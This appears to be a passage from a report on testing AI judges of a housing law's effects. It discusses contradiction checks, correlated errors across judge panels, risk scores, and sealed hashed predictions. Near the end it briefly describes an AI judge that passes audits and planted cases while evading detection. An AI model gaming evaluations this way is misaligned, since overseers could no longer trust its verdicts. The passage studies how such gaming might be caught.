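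Suppose a judge gives a 60% chance that the housing law will lower rents by 2060. Asked separately, it gives 70% if there is a recession and 65% if there is not. The overall probability has to lie between 65% and 70%, so at least one of the three numbers is off by 2.5 points or more. Officials can work this out in 2030, without waiting to see what happens to rents.

The same approach works for some questions of value. Suppose the judge approves a law that saves tenants $6 billion and costs owners $10 billion, but rejects one that saves tenants $8 billion and costs owners $12 billion. If only the dollars matter, approving the first law means valuing a tenant's dollar at more than 1.67 times an owner's, and rejecting the second means valuing it at less than 1.5 times, so no single weighting supports both verdicts. If the laws also differ in other ways, such as how many people they evict, both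 verdicts might be defensible.

A judge may also change its verdict on the same question because both answers are reasonable, and then neither verdict is a mistake. But when a question has exactly one right answer, contradictions give a minimum error rate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. One verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 7.35% of its verdicts across both orders are wrong.

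The true error rate can be much higher. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts on the same test, which proves that at least 16% were wrong. According to the answer key, about 54% were wrong. Most of these mistakes would not have shown up as contradictions, because the judge made them whichever answer came first.

More checks would catch more mistakes, but a judge that applied a false theory consistently could still pass them all.

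### Asking several judges

Agreement among judges is strong evidence if their mistakes are independent. Suppose five judges are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. They will all be right 0.8⁵, or about 32.8%, of the time, and all wrong 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the time. A unanimous verdict is therefore right with probability

0.328 / (0.328 + 0.0003) ≈ 99.9%.

Now suppose that half the time the judges share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. They will be unanimously right on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.328 = 56.4% of questions and unanimously wrong on about 10%. A unanimous verdict is then right only

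0.564 / (0.564 + 0.100) ≈ 85%

of the time, which is not much better than asking one judge. The judges will also be unanimous about twice as often, on 66% of questions instead of 33%, so officials might trust the panel more when they should trust it less.

The correlation between any two judges' errors in this example is 0.5, and researchers have measured similar values in real judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for correlated rent forecasts, the three are worth

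3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much the same with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, their verdict matched the majority human label 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

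Some of these errors may only be disagreements with a popular answer, since the sentences can be ambiguous. But the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.0 independent judges on another test whose answers were less open to dispute. Using one judge from each family, or asking judges to reason before answering, did not make their errors more independent.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are. They adjusted for accuracy because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern.

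They also found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% compared with 41%. Officials who keep a model from judging its own housing plan may therefore still get a biased verdict from a similar model.

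A more varied panel is more independent but may not be more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was worth 3.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the six alone. But its majority verdicts were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. Asking one model repeatedly is usually worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated verdicts from the same model.

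Shared errors can also make a weak result look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers and treated the 1,000 votes as separate pieces of evidence. In 28% of such comparisons on one kind of task, this produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair only once. Similarly, if ten judges read reports on the same 100 housing laws, the sample is still only 100 laws.

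In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) look for doubtful verdicts without an answer key. Their risk score rises when the panel of judges is unsure, when one judge's confidence does not fit the pattern of the others' answers, and, where they can test it, when verdicts change under different instructions or a different order of answers. On one multiple-choice test, panels got about 23% of all questions wrong, but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

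The score can reveal problems that a vote misses. In one case, a panel was unanimous and wrong, but the judges' probabilities had shifted unusually far when the two answers swapped places. Ba and colleagues warn that a verdict with a low risk score can still be wrong, because judges may share a bias that none of these signals reveals. Officials still need some cases with trusted answers to learn how often that happens.

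### Sealing verdicts until the outcome arrives

For questions that later events will settle, officials can record a judge's verdicts now and score them later. To prove that nobody has altered the record, they can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone can recompute the code when the officials release the text, and even a small edit would give a different result. If the verdict is only "better off" or "worse off", officials should add a long random number to the text before computing the code, or people could work out the verdict by computing the code for each.

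The sealed record should include the scoring rule and everything needed to identify the judge. Usami and colleagues consider a judge new if its model, prompt template, rubric, settings, serving software or method of reading the output changes. A good record for one version is therefore weaker evidence about another.

Sealing a judge's verdict until the outcome is known rules out some explanations of success that an audit of past events cannot. The judge could not have learned the outcome in training, and officials could not have adjusted its instructions to fit it. A sealed verdict also can't influence the outcome, for instance by leading parliament to repeal the law. But officials can't use a verdict while it is sealed, so they might publish some and keep others sealed as a test.

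Officials also have to release the failures. Suppose 20 judges each seal ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. The chance that a particular judge gets at least nine right is about 1.1%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − (1 − 0.011)²⁰ ≈ 20%.

Publishing a full list of the judges at the start would prevent someone from presenting the luckiest one as an expert.

Sealing a judge's predictions does not help test its estimate of what rents across the whole country would have been without the law, though officials could seal predictions for the districts chosen by lottery.

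### Combining the tests for the housing law

Different tests apply to different parts of the question.

| Part of the question | Most useful tests | What a good result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to rents and commuting times by 2060? | Random audits and expert corrections | An error rate for individual verdicts and a margin of error for averages |
| What did the law do in its first five years, in districts chosen by lottery? | Sealed predictions | Accuracy on effects of this size and duration |
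| What did the law do to the whole country by 2060? | Simulated countries and contradiction checks | Accuracy in the simulated countries, and no contradictions found in its account of the real one |
| Did the gains outweigh the losses? | Contradiction checks and planted cases with an obvious answer | One weighting applied throughout, and no approval of plainly terrible laws |

Results in one row do not make up for missing results in another. An error rate below 1% on rent records is weak evidence that a judge's thirty-year counterfactual is accurate. A judge could also estimate five-year effects well but miss a change that takes a generation, such as people having children later because they can't afford a larger home. Simulations could test for this only if their designers had thought to include such a change.

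Many of the tests also depend on what people can recognise, so an evaluation simulator could do well in audits, planted cases and contradiction checks. Sealed predictions would expose it only when events surprised the people checking it. But evidence from inside the model might give officials another reason to investigate.

Suppose a judge nevertheless did well on every test. In 2060 officials could report that the median rent was $1,500 and that the judge's error rate on such facts was probably below 1%. They could also report its estimate that the rent would have been $1,650 without the law, and explain that it had predicted five-year effects well but that nobody had been able to test it over thirty years in a real country. If its estimates of the total gains and losses matched the earlier figures, they could add that, counting only these amounts, the law did more good than harm if a tenant's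 dollar was worth more than 1.67 owners' dollars, though the tests would not show whether it was.
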